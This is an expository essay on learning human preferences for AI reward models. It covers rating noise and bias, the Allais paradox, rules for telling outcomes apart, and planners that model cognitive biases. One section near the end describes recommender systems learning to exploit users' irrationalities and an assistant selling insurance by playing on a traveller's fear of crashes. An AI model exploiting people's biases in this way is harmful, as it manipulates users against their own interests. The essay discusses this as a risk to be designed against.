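Some experimental evidence supports the contrast between noise and bias. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) describes models that combine the scores of several judges to predict human ratings. With random noise in 30% of the training ratings, the models still explained more than half of the variation in ratings. With systematic distortions in 50% of them, the models explained less than 40%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second comes from a larger share of corrupted data.

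Other results show that a systematic error can be harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the ratings hardly changed reward models' scores on RewardBench, a benchmark on which guessing scores about 0.5. Random corruption did more harm, with scores falling from 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were corrupted to 0.757 when half were and 0.532 when all were.

These findings are easier to reconcile because the experiments measured different things. If a generous rater adds a point to every answer, a model that predicts ratings will be off by a point. But the differences between the ratings stay the same, and a reward model needs only those differences. A bias damages the reward function when it favours some answers over others, as anchoring would if a high number appeared before only some of the products.

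### Using known biases to set the complexity

Perhaps psychology can determine the right level of complexity if data can't. In working notes on the online forum LessWrong, three people proposed using well-known biases to find it. They represent what a system learns as a collection of comparisons between possible worlds. These comparisons may be circular or incomplete, and a setting called abstraction controls how closely they follow behaviour. At the concrete extreme, the system might infer that humans want to raise their left arm by 2 cm on 7 May 2022 if they are in a particular place, and at the abstract extreme, that they care only about money.

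The notes use scope neglect to show how a bias could help locate the right setting between these extremes. Scope neglect is people's tendency to give nearly the same answer whatever the size of the problem. Suppose someone would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000. This is a mistake if they want to save as many birds as possible, but it makes sense if they want the most pleasure from saving birds at the lowest cost, because saving more birds feels no better. The second account fits the behaviour more closely. But psychologists call scope neglect a bias, and the notes take this as a sign that the first account describes what people really want.

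The notes compare a person's values to the specification for HTTP, the set of rules by which web browsers and servers exchange pages. The specification has some gaps and perhaps some contradictions. A browser implements the specification and settles every detail it leaves open, but anywhere the browser departs from the specification is a bug. In this analogy, the brain is the implementation and biases are the bugs.

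The analogy is a good argument against copying every detail of behaviour. Its weakness is that people can check a browser against its written specification, but no such specification exists for a person. The system has to infer a person's preferences from behaviour that includes mistakes.

The notes give two pseudocode procedures for finding the right level of abstraction. Both take a list of known biases and a learner that can produce comparisons at any level from 0 (most concrete) to 1 (most abstract). The first, lcpf ("lowest complexity perfect fit"), starts at 1 and works down until the comparisons contain every bias on the list. The second, hcpf, starts at 0 and works up until they do. The notes conclude that people's actual, inconsistent preferences lie somewhere between the two results.

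To use the keyboard as a test, suppose the learner has five levels and anchoring is the only bias on the list. Anchoring appears as a contradiction because the person prefers the keyboard to $30 after hearing a high number but $30 to the keyboard after hearing a low one.

| Abstraction | What the learner records | Does the contradiction appear? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every offer, with its own date and place | No, because no two offers concern the same thing |
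| 0.25 | A price for each product and each number heard | No, because the number makes it a different purchase |
| 0.5 | Every offer for each product, without the number heard | Yes |
| 0.75 | One price for each product | No |
| 1 | A desire for money and nothing else | No |

Both procedures stop at 0.5, which excludes the lookup table at one end and the love of money at the other, as intended. But at that level the contradiction is part of the learned preferences. Most designers would want the single price at 0.75, which lies outside the bounds. The notes partly allow for this, since they recommend stopping somewhat to the simpler side of lcpf, perhaps with known human values as a guide. Past lcpf, however, the known biases no longer limit how simple the model can become.

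The trouble comes from using two different definitions of bias. In the discussion of birds, a bias is a gap between a person's values and their behaviour. In the pseudocode, it is a pattern within the learned comparisons. Scope neglect is a bias only in the first sense. Someone who is nearly indifferent between saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000 isn't contradicting themselves, so there may be no inconsistency for the procedures to find. Adding the indifference to the list would make the problem worse, because the procedures would then reject the preference for saving as many birds as possible, which is the true preference according to the notes.

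The bounds hold for people's actual preferences, including their contradictions, if those preferences contain every bias on the list and the learner produces them at some level. The pseudocode assumes both conditions and can't check either.

The bounds also protect less against underfitting than the notes suggest. Simplifying a model may remove a rare but important wish, such as keeping a promise to a dead friend, yet leave every bias on the list, because a strong bias that shows up every day can survive a good deal of simplification. The notes raise the possibility of also filtering for known consistent preferences, but point out that these may have no recognisable form for a procedure to look for.

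The list of biases depends on a normative assumption. Scope neglect belongs on it only if people want to save as many birds as possible, and whether they want that is the question at issue. The list can still be useful. Nearly everyone agrees that social security numbers shouldn't affect how much someone will pay for a keyboard, and a designer could use a few clear cases like this to choose a level of abstraction for the unclear ones. But that would work only if errors and values generally disappeared at different levels of abstraction, and the notes give no reason to expect that they do.

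### The Allais choices and the price of regret

In the keyboard table, the contradiction vanished at 0.25 because the model treated a keyboard after hearing 80 and a keyboard after hearing 20 as different things. Whether a person looks biased can therefore depend on how finely a designer describes outcomes. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades, often over a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The notes cite these choices as an example of a known bias that an overfitted model would fail to show.

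The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version with 100 numbered lottery tickets, one of which wins at random:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

People tend to choose A over B because A is certain. Between C and D, they tend to choose D because the chances of winning are almost equal and the prize is bigger. Yet A differs from B in the same way that C differs from D. Tickets 35–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice.

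Suppose the person maximises expected utility and $0 has a utility of 0. Choosing A over B then means 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500). Choosing D over C means the reverse, so no utility function for money can satisfy both conditions.

The contradiction disappears if the $0 in option B becomes "$0 with regret". Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing B will know that they gave up a certain $2,400, while someone who chose D had a good chance of getting nothing whichever option they picked. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility and the regret is as bad as losing an amount r. On average, A is worth $2,400 and B is worth $2,409 minus a hundredth of r. C is worth $816 and D is worth $825. If r is more than $900, the person maximises expected utility by choosing A and D.

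Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that this redescription attaches regret only where it is convenient. Someone who chose A or C misses an extra $100 if they draw ticket 20, and someone who chose B or D misses $2,400 if they draw ticket 1. If regret means missing what the other option would have paid on the same ticket, it is the same in the choice between A and B as in the choice between C and D. Someone who consistently avoids regret would therefore choose A and C, or B and D. Regret can produce the usual choices if the two options have separate draws, but the theory then gives up the principle that the redescription was meant to save.

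Disappointment works better, because it compares a prize with what the same option could have paid on other tickets. Suppose each dollar a prize falls below the option's average hurts as much as losing another 50 cents. A is still worth $2,400, and B falls to about $2,394. C is worth about $547 and D about $549, so the person chooses A and D, as most people do. But the value of a ticket then depends on what the other tickets pay, which is inconsistent with expected utility theory when outcomes are described only in money. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a properly worked-out psychological account can't both keep the principle and reproduce the choices.

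For overfitting, the difference between a label and a rule matters more than saving expected utility theory, which a designer may not care much about. The label "with regret" fits these four options but predicts nothing about any others. The 50-cent rule has one adjustable number and makes predictions for every lottery with money prizes, so new choices could prove it wrong. If it predicts them correctly, the designer has learned something stable about the person, though not whether the person wants to avoid disappointment or would rather ignore it.

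Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais offered these choices as those of a rational man and as an argument against expected utility theory. Listing them as known biases assumes he was wrong about that.

### Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart

If designers can relabel outcomes freely, they can make any behaviour consistent. Baccelli and Mongin recall the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero". The philosopher John Broome discussed the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using a character called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because staying home would be cowardly.

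Maurice prefers staying at home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are cyclic, but the cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two different outcomes, one when the alternative is Rome and another when it is mountaineering. That division seems reasonable. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Dividing "Fiat" according to the alternative makes Herb consistent too, and the same method could make anyone's preferences consistent.

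Broome counts two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. A Fiat share pays the same whatever else Herb could have bought, so he has no justification for counting it as two outcomes. If staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, it is a worse outcome in that case, and Maurice may count it separately.

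The rule conflicts with a view held by followers of David Hume, as Broome explains in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). They hold that no preference is irrational in itself, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. But people can explain away every bad combination unless certain individual preferences also count as irrational, such as Herb's preference for one Fiat share over an identical one. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either give up Hume's view or allow any pattern of choices.

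James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate position in 1996 with a test that uses only the person's own preferences. Maurice says he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome when those are his options, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. So he should also prefer staying at home in that situation to mountaineering. He can never face this choice in real life, because turning down mountaineering would make staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are circular after all.

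The test rules some people out, but not always the right ones. Herb can pass it if his imaginary preferences are as odd as his real ones. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Mauricette, who fails it despite having good reasons. She makes the same choices as Maurice, but she goes mountaineering because she loves skiing, and avoids Rome because knowing that she could have stayed at home makes her homesick there. She would still rather ski than stay at home when the alternative is Rome. A longer test could instead split "Rome" into two options, according to whether she could have stayed at home, but the tester would first have to know which comparison matters to her.

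Mamou replies to Broome that decision theory assumes someone has already listed everything a person cares about, and checks whether the person's preferences over that list are consistent. It was never meant to choose the description. This reply answers the charge that the theory is empty, but it doesn't help the designer of a learning system, who has to write the list.

### Whether a learning system could use the rule

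Broome's rule gives useful answers in easy cases. Hearing the number 80 doesn't change a keyboard, so a system that followed the rule would not count "a keyboard after hearing 80" as a separate outcome. For the driver who fears flying, three hours of dread in an aircraft are worse than three calm hours, so the system could count them separately. The driver's false belief that a safe flight is dangerous doesn't make the flight more dangerous, so the belief alone wouldn't justify a new outcome, although any dread it caused might.

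But these answers depend on knowing what makes a preference reasonable, and the system can't learn that from choices alone. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having refused to climb one. Whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to divide the outcome depends on whether it makes staying at home worse. That depends on whether Maurice is right to let the feeling count, which the rule was supposed to settle. Experts disagree even when they apply the rule to the original story. Filipović takes Broome to accept Maurice's distinction if staying at home really is cowardly, while Mamou takes the rule to imply that the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome.

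Filipović argues that every rule of this kind faces the same difficulty. If the person's own concerns determine which outcomes count as different, almost any set of choices will satisfy the rule, because people usually have some reason for choosing differently in two situations. A learning system that uses the rule will then overfit. If an outside standard determines this instead, someone has to supply a theory of which concerns are acceptable, and that theory may need to vary with the setting. A designer who supplies this theory makes a normative assumption, as does a designer who lists known biases.

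A system could also ask people directly, as Dreier's test suggests. This might work for Maurice, who can explain what he finds cowardly. Baccelli and Mongin doubt it would work for the Allais choices. People can readily say they would have regretted choosing B, but this doesn't show that they regard its $0 as a different outcome from the $0 in D. They may not even understand the question of whether the two outcomes differ.

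The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another option: choosing the description that best balances fit and simplicity across all of a person's attitudes. A system could then include regret only if it helped to explain many of the person's other choices, such as paying extra for refundable tickets or refusing to check lottery numbers they nearly played. This is also a form of regularisation, and it would remove one-off excuses like Herb's but keep a bias that affects much of a person's life.

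The designer can also account for the Allais pattern without changing the outcomes. Lara Buchak's decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, gives $0 the same value in every lottery and explains the pattern by how people weigh good chances against bad risks. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers to keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the complications in the utility function, though he allows that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. The choice affects more than convenience if the designer wants an AI system to pursue the utility function, because if the Allais pattern is an error, including it in that function makes the error part of the system's goal.

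## The case for modelling biases separately from preferences

If the Allais pattern is an error, a designer can model it in the planner instead of the reward function, and some researchers would do the same with all of people's systematic errors. The whole model may be as complicated as one that puts every quirk in the reward function, but it doesn't treat the errors as goals. However, someone has to describe the errors correctly, because any mistake in the planner will distort the reward function.

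### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) develops an early version of this approach. It addresses cases like someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats errors as random noise could predict this person's behaviour well but wrongly infer that they value smoking.

Their planner can hold false beliefs, and it can discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward loses value quickly at first and slowly after that. In one version, a reward after d days counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. Yet they would rather have $110 in 31 days, which counts as about $3.44, than $100 in 30 days, which counts as about $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind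 and take the $100.

Evans and colleagues simulated people with this bias in a small town with a vegetarian café and two doughnut shops. Alice doesn't foresee her own changes of mind. She takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route. The algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience and noise are, given the route a person took.

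In one test, a simulated person ate doughnuts twice and took the long way round to the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, while a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same case to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is hardly different from an even split. Agreement with people also shows only that the algorithm interprets behaviour much as they do, and they could be wrong.

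### Why mistakes can be informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that biases can make preferences easier to infer, provided the designer knows what the biases are.

They started from the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead. It defines the value of a situation as the value of the best action available there:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

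Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and s′ is a situation that might follow, with probability P. The planner adds the immediate reward r to the value of the next situation, which it discounts by γ, a number between 0 and 1. It averages over everything that might happen and picks the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues produced eight types of irrationality by changing one part of the equation at a time:

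| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting irrationality |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Pick better actions more often, but not always | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities | Exaggerate likely outcomes, or exaggerate good or bad ones | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Shrink large gains and losses, and weigh losses differently | Prospect bias, which includes loss aversion |
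| Adding present and future | Count the peak reward instead of the sum | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| Discounting | Discount more steeply, stop planning after a few steps, or discount hyperbolically | Three kinds of short-sightedness |

Researchers can't observe a real person's true reward function, so Chan and colleagues simulated people in 20 random decision problems. Each problem had ten situations and two actions. Three situations carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. An inference program received up to 30 of a simulated person's moves, along with the type and strength of their irrationality, and calculated the exact probability of each reward function.

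For every type of bias except prospect bias, at least one strength led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. Optimism of a certain strength worked best. However, Chan and colleagues compared the best strength of each type, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inferences worse. The result therefore doesn't show that most biased people's preferences are easier to infer than rational people's.

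A perfectly rational person often behaves in the same way under very different reward functions. Whether they prefer A to B by one, two or three units, they always choose A, so an observer can't infer the size of the gap from their choices. Someone who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 would choose A about 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively, so an observer who sees enough choices can work out which gap is right. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems, rational behaviour carries no information about the reward function, while Boltzmann behaviour determines it completely.

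Systematic biases can also make preferences easier to infer. In one of Chan and colleagues' grid-based problems, a rational person always detours around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards. A person who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller, nearer reward if it is worth anything to them, so their choice shows whether they value it. Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their preferred speed. Among those who planned three steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road. The three-step drivers' behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify which of four reward functions they had, while the seven-step drivers' behaviour provided almost none.

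### When the model of the bias is wrong

These benefits depend on knowing the bias precisely. When Chan and colleagues assumed that everyone followed the Boltzmann model, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a bigger one lies beyond their planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann model, that walk is evidence that the bigger reward isn't worth much more to them, so the program assigns a high probability to a false conclusion.

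The same experiments suggest that even a rough model of people's biases can be useful. In many cases, a program that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than leaving short-sightedness out of the model.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the planner can cause a large error in the inferred reward function when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the designer assumes but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it places the person's oddities at precisely the actions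 the designer happened to record.

Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers it to choose something else. The expected squared error in the reward function is then at most a fixed multiple of the average gap between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, but in their experiments many common biases satisfied it, and small errors in the planner had little effect on the inferred rewards. Tests with recordings of real people gave the same result.

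This is a good reason to keep improving models of bias, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is knowing whether the planner is right. Hong and colleagues assume that a designer with the right planner could identify one true reward function from the behaviour. They don't explain how the designer would verify the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone isn't enough to do so.

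### Learning the planner from data

Psychologists haven't catalogued every human bias, so it would be convenient for a system to learn the planner as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They illustrate the problem with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A system that instead attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

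Shah and colleagues simulated twelve people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One person planned perfectly, and five had biases: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. The other six were the same people with Boltzmann noise added. Instead of a fixed planner, Shah and colleagues used a neural network that is structured like the Bellman calculation and can learn how a particular person plans.

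In one method, Shah and colleagues gave the system both the person's rewards and their behaviour on 7,000 grids. The system learned the planner from these and then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 new grids. Another method, which used no known rewards, first trained the planner network to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they matched the person's behaviour. For comparison, they also trained networks to imitate a perfectly rational or a Boltzmann planner and left them unchanged.

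They scored each method by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. On average, the method with known rewards earned 89.5%, compared with 79.7% when the system assumed Boltzmann noise and 67.0% when it assumed optimal planning. Averaging the noiseless and noisy people separately gives a more complicated picture:

| Planner | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
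|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts near rationality and learns everything jointly | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Network that learns everything jointly without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal planning | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

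For people without noise, learning the planner was no better on average than assuming that everyone planned perfectly, although five of the six had biases. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased person usually reaches the best square eventually, and a system needs only the location of that square to do well. Most of the advantage over the optimal assumption therefore came from handling noise. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the method with known rewards earned nearly 99% and the Boltzmann assumption earned about 76%. For people who were both noisy and overconfident, the learned planner did slightly worse than the Boltzmann assumption.

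The method that started from nothing earned 2.6%, yet it predicted people's behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the method that started near rationality. A person seeking a reward behaves exactly like one trying to minimise the opposite reward, so a method can predict accurately with a reward function that is backwards. The rational starting point supplied the missing normative assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

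The learned planner also introduced errors of its own. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed perfect planning, it earned 98.1% for the person who did plan perfectly, and it did better than the learned planner for each of the five noiseless people with biases. For those five, the network's approximations therefore did more harm than ignoring the biases. But the exact calculation earned only 8.7% for the person who had noise and no bias, and it did equally badly when that person was also overconfident. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to combine flexible learning with knowledge of specific biases, at least until neural networks became better at planning.

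Learning a planner from known rewards requires situations where people's goals are obvious. Driving is a reasonable candidate, since nearly everyone wants to arrive without a crash. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) uses driving to study biases in attention. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, may tend to ignore ice. In its model, drivers notice only some of the objects around them, mostly those that matter for their plans, but a bias can make them more or less likely to notice cones, ice or parked cars.

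Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 short drives. They estimated the tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than the tendency to ignore parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. The larger penalty made drivers pay attention to parked cars even when they were biased towards ignoring them, so the bias seldom affected what they did. The most dangerous biases may therefore be the hardest for designers to learn by watching people's ordinary behaviour.

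A bias learned from someone's driving may also not apply elsewhere. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they call this a strong assumption because people have different habits of thought in different areas of life. For example, the driver who fears flying may judge the dangers of the road quite well.

### Errors in comparing answers

When annotators compare a chatbot's answers, the planner has to describe how they judge. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers annotators who look harder at some pairs than others. It replaces β(r(A) − r(B)) in the Boltzmann formula with η + β(r(A) − r(B)), where β depends on how much attention the pair receives and η is a default tendency to favour one answer, perhaps because its format is familiar. An even split between two answers can then mean either that they are equally good or that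 one has a serious flaw few people notice.

Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when most annotators get each comparison right. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. 60% of annotators choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C because C's flaw is obvious when compared with B. A standard reward model trained equally on the three pairs ranks B first, because B's large win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins.

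Adding attention to the model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies would produce exactly the same comparisons. The designer needs another kind of evidence, and Xing suggests response times. In a dataset of 31,854 judgements, 25 people chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice gave almost none. Judging angles is much simpler than judging a chatbot's answers, so we don't yet know how well this works for preferences. Horter and colleagues take a rougher approach and lower β whenever a language model flags a comparison as possibly biased.

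Annotators can also have false beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. An annotator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may drive off the edge if it is clumsy. The paper proposes a planner in which people judge each action by how well they expect the system to perform afterwards. In a study with human participants, people's beliefs about a system's abilities affected their stated preferences, and simple priming could change both.

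A separate planner is most useful in cases like this. The annotator wants the car to arrive safely and prefers the cliff road only because they are mistaken about how the car drives. A reward function that rewarded taking cliff roads would be wrong for every car, while one that rewarded safe arrival would send a clumsy car inland.

### Training people to fit the model

People's judgements are difficult to describe, so perhaps designers could teach people to judge in a way that is easier to describe. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared short stretches of driving.

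People can compare stretches of driving in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned during each stretch (partial return) or judge how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving (regret). A vehicle that picks up coins while heading away from its destination may do well on partial return and badly on regret. A system that assumes people are using one measure when they are using the other can learn the wrong rewards.

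Displaying one of the two scores beside each stretch moved people's answers towards that score, and the system learned better reward functions as a result. A real designer couldn't do this, because calculating the scores requires already knowing the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried teaching participants, in groups of ten, to estimate the scores themselves. Training in either score changed the answers substantially. Training in regret also improved the reward functions the system learned. Training in partial return made them worse, which the researchers attribute to the limited information that partial return gives about the rewards.

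The training was less reliable in a new setting. Participants who learned partial return in the delivery game went on using it in a game about a spaceship, but those who learned regret did not differ measurably from the untrained group. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculations had tired them out. The reward functions still improved in both groups. A simpler option was to change only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret.

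Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check this in their game because they had assigned the points. An annotator judging medical advice or poetry brings their own standards, and nobody could easily tell whether the training had changed those too. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, since this can make their goals easier to infer.

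### People who are still learning what they like

The planner described so far models a person who makes the same kinds of mistake throughout. But many people get better with practice, or discover their tastes as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries musicals and many other kinds of film before realising that they like thrillers best. A system that treats the early choices as settled preferences will recommend too many musicals.

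They consider two sorts of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. A system that assumes this person's latest choice is their favourite will do almost as well as they do. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee learning much more than which option is the favourite. Someone who watches nothing but thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy all films equally, and would behave the same either way. If the thrillers ran out, the system would have no basis for recommending anything else.

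The second sort of learner gradually discovers their true rewards but always chooses according to the Boltzmann model. They still watch some films they like less, and how often they do so shows how much less they like them. If they settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, and β is 1, thrillers are worth about 0.7 units more than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 units more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a system can learn the full reward function by counting choices this way, as long as the person tries every option and learns quickly enough. The average error then shrinks as choices accumulate, because the early experiments make up a smaller share of them.

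As in Chan and colleagues' experiments, someone who never makes mistakes reveals less than someone who makes mistakes of a known kind. In the proof, the system has to know the value of β in advance and assume that the person eventually learns their own rewards perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't realistic for people with limited time and attention.

### The danger of knowing people's biases

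A system with a good model of human bias can help people avoid mistakes or cause them to make more. Gorman and Armstrong argue that an AI that knows only people's preferences has to offer them something of value to achieve its goals, while one that knows only their irrationalities has to exploit them. In their simulation of video recommendations, the system that started with knowledge of users' irrationalities at first exploited those irrationalities as much as possible, then became less harmful as it learned what users liked.

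The advice to learn preferences instead of biases counts against Shah and colleagues' most successful method, which learns the biases first. After the first stage, their system has a detailed model of a person's errors, but it has information about that person's preferences only in the training tasks. If designers gave it control over anything important at that point, or if it pursued some other goal, such as keeping people watching, it could use the model of their errors to exploit their weaknesses.

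The best reply is that a system can learn about biases even if its model leaves them out. In the same simulation, even a system that started with no knowledge of the user learned to exploit irrationalities by observing which videos the user finished, and it ended up behaving like the system that had known everything from the start. A recommender can learn that cliff-hangers keep people watching without labelling this a bias. Keeping biases in the reward function is no safer, because the system then has the same information and is rewarded for using it.

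The system's goal also seems to matter more than its knowledge, since only the system that optimised for users' preferences left them better off. This supports modelling biases separately from preferences, because a system can't optimise for what people want if its model doesn't distinguish that from what they can't resist.

The reply doesn't remove the danger entirely. A system needs time to discover people's weaknesses for itself, and its designers might notice what it is doing in that time. A ready-made model of bias removes that delay. Designers could use one system to infer the reward function and pass only that function to a second system that acts, but the second system would start learning about people's biases as soon as it dealt with people. An assistant that knows the driver who fears flying overrates vivid dangers can show them the accident figures before they book. An assistant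 that earns a commission on travel insurance can use the same knowledge to sell them a policy by describing a crash.

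## The case that no unbiased preference lies underneath

The assistant that corrects the driver's fear and the one that exploits it both rely on the assumption that the driver has a sensible preference for safety beneath an exaggerated fear. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers doubt that such a preference always exists.

Economists often discuss this using an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and then said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But they point out that we still can't tell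 whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. The time of day shouldn't affect their choice, but this doesn't show that choosing an apple is more rational than choosing a Mars bar.

### The inner rational agent

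Preference purification treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. In one example, which closely resembles modelling biases in a planner, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave contradictory answers to survey questions about health risks. In 2001, three economists proposed fitting a model in which the patient distorts probabilities and gives extra weight to losses. The doctor would then remove both distortions and choose the treatment the corrected model favours.

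Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent, with consistent preferences about everything, trapped inside a psychological shell that gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly. Psychologists can explain a good deal about the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or where its consistent preferences come from. Slow, reflective thinking is an obvious candidate for the inner agent, but we can't assume that it could produce a full set of preferences by itself, because it probably evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and may mainly support it.

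They also question whether the distortions are errors. In the doctor's model, people would make the usual Allais choices because they treat the step from a 99% to a 100% chance as larger than the step from 10% to 11%. Under purification, this is a mistake about probability. But the experimenter tells people the probabilities, and someone who has just heard that an outcome has a 1% chance would presumably say 1% if asked. So they don't hold a false belief about the probabilities, even though they choose as if they did.

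In a thought experiment by Infante and colleagues, Joe goes to a cafeteria and picks cream cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, whose book *Nudge* popularised the use of such effects in public policy, would judge Joe's interests by what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who has all these advantages but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge may not settle how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasoning doesn't rank one above the other, he can take whichever is more prominent without making a mistake.

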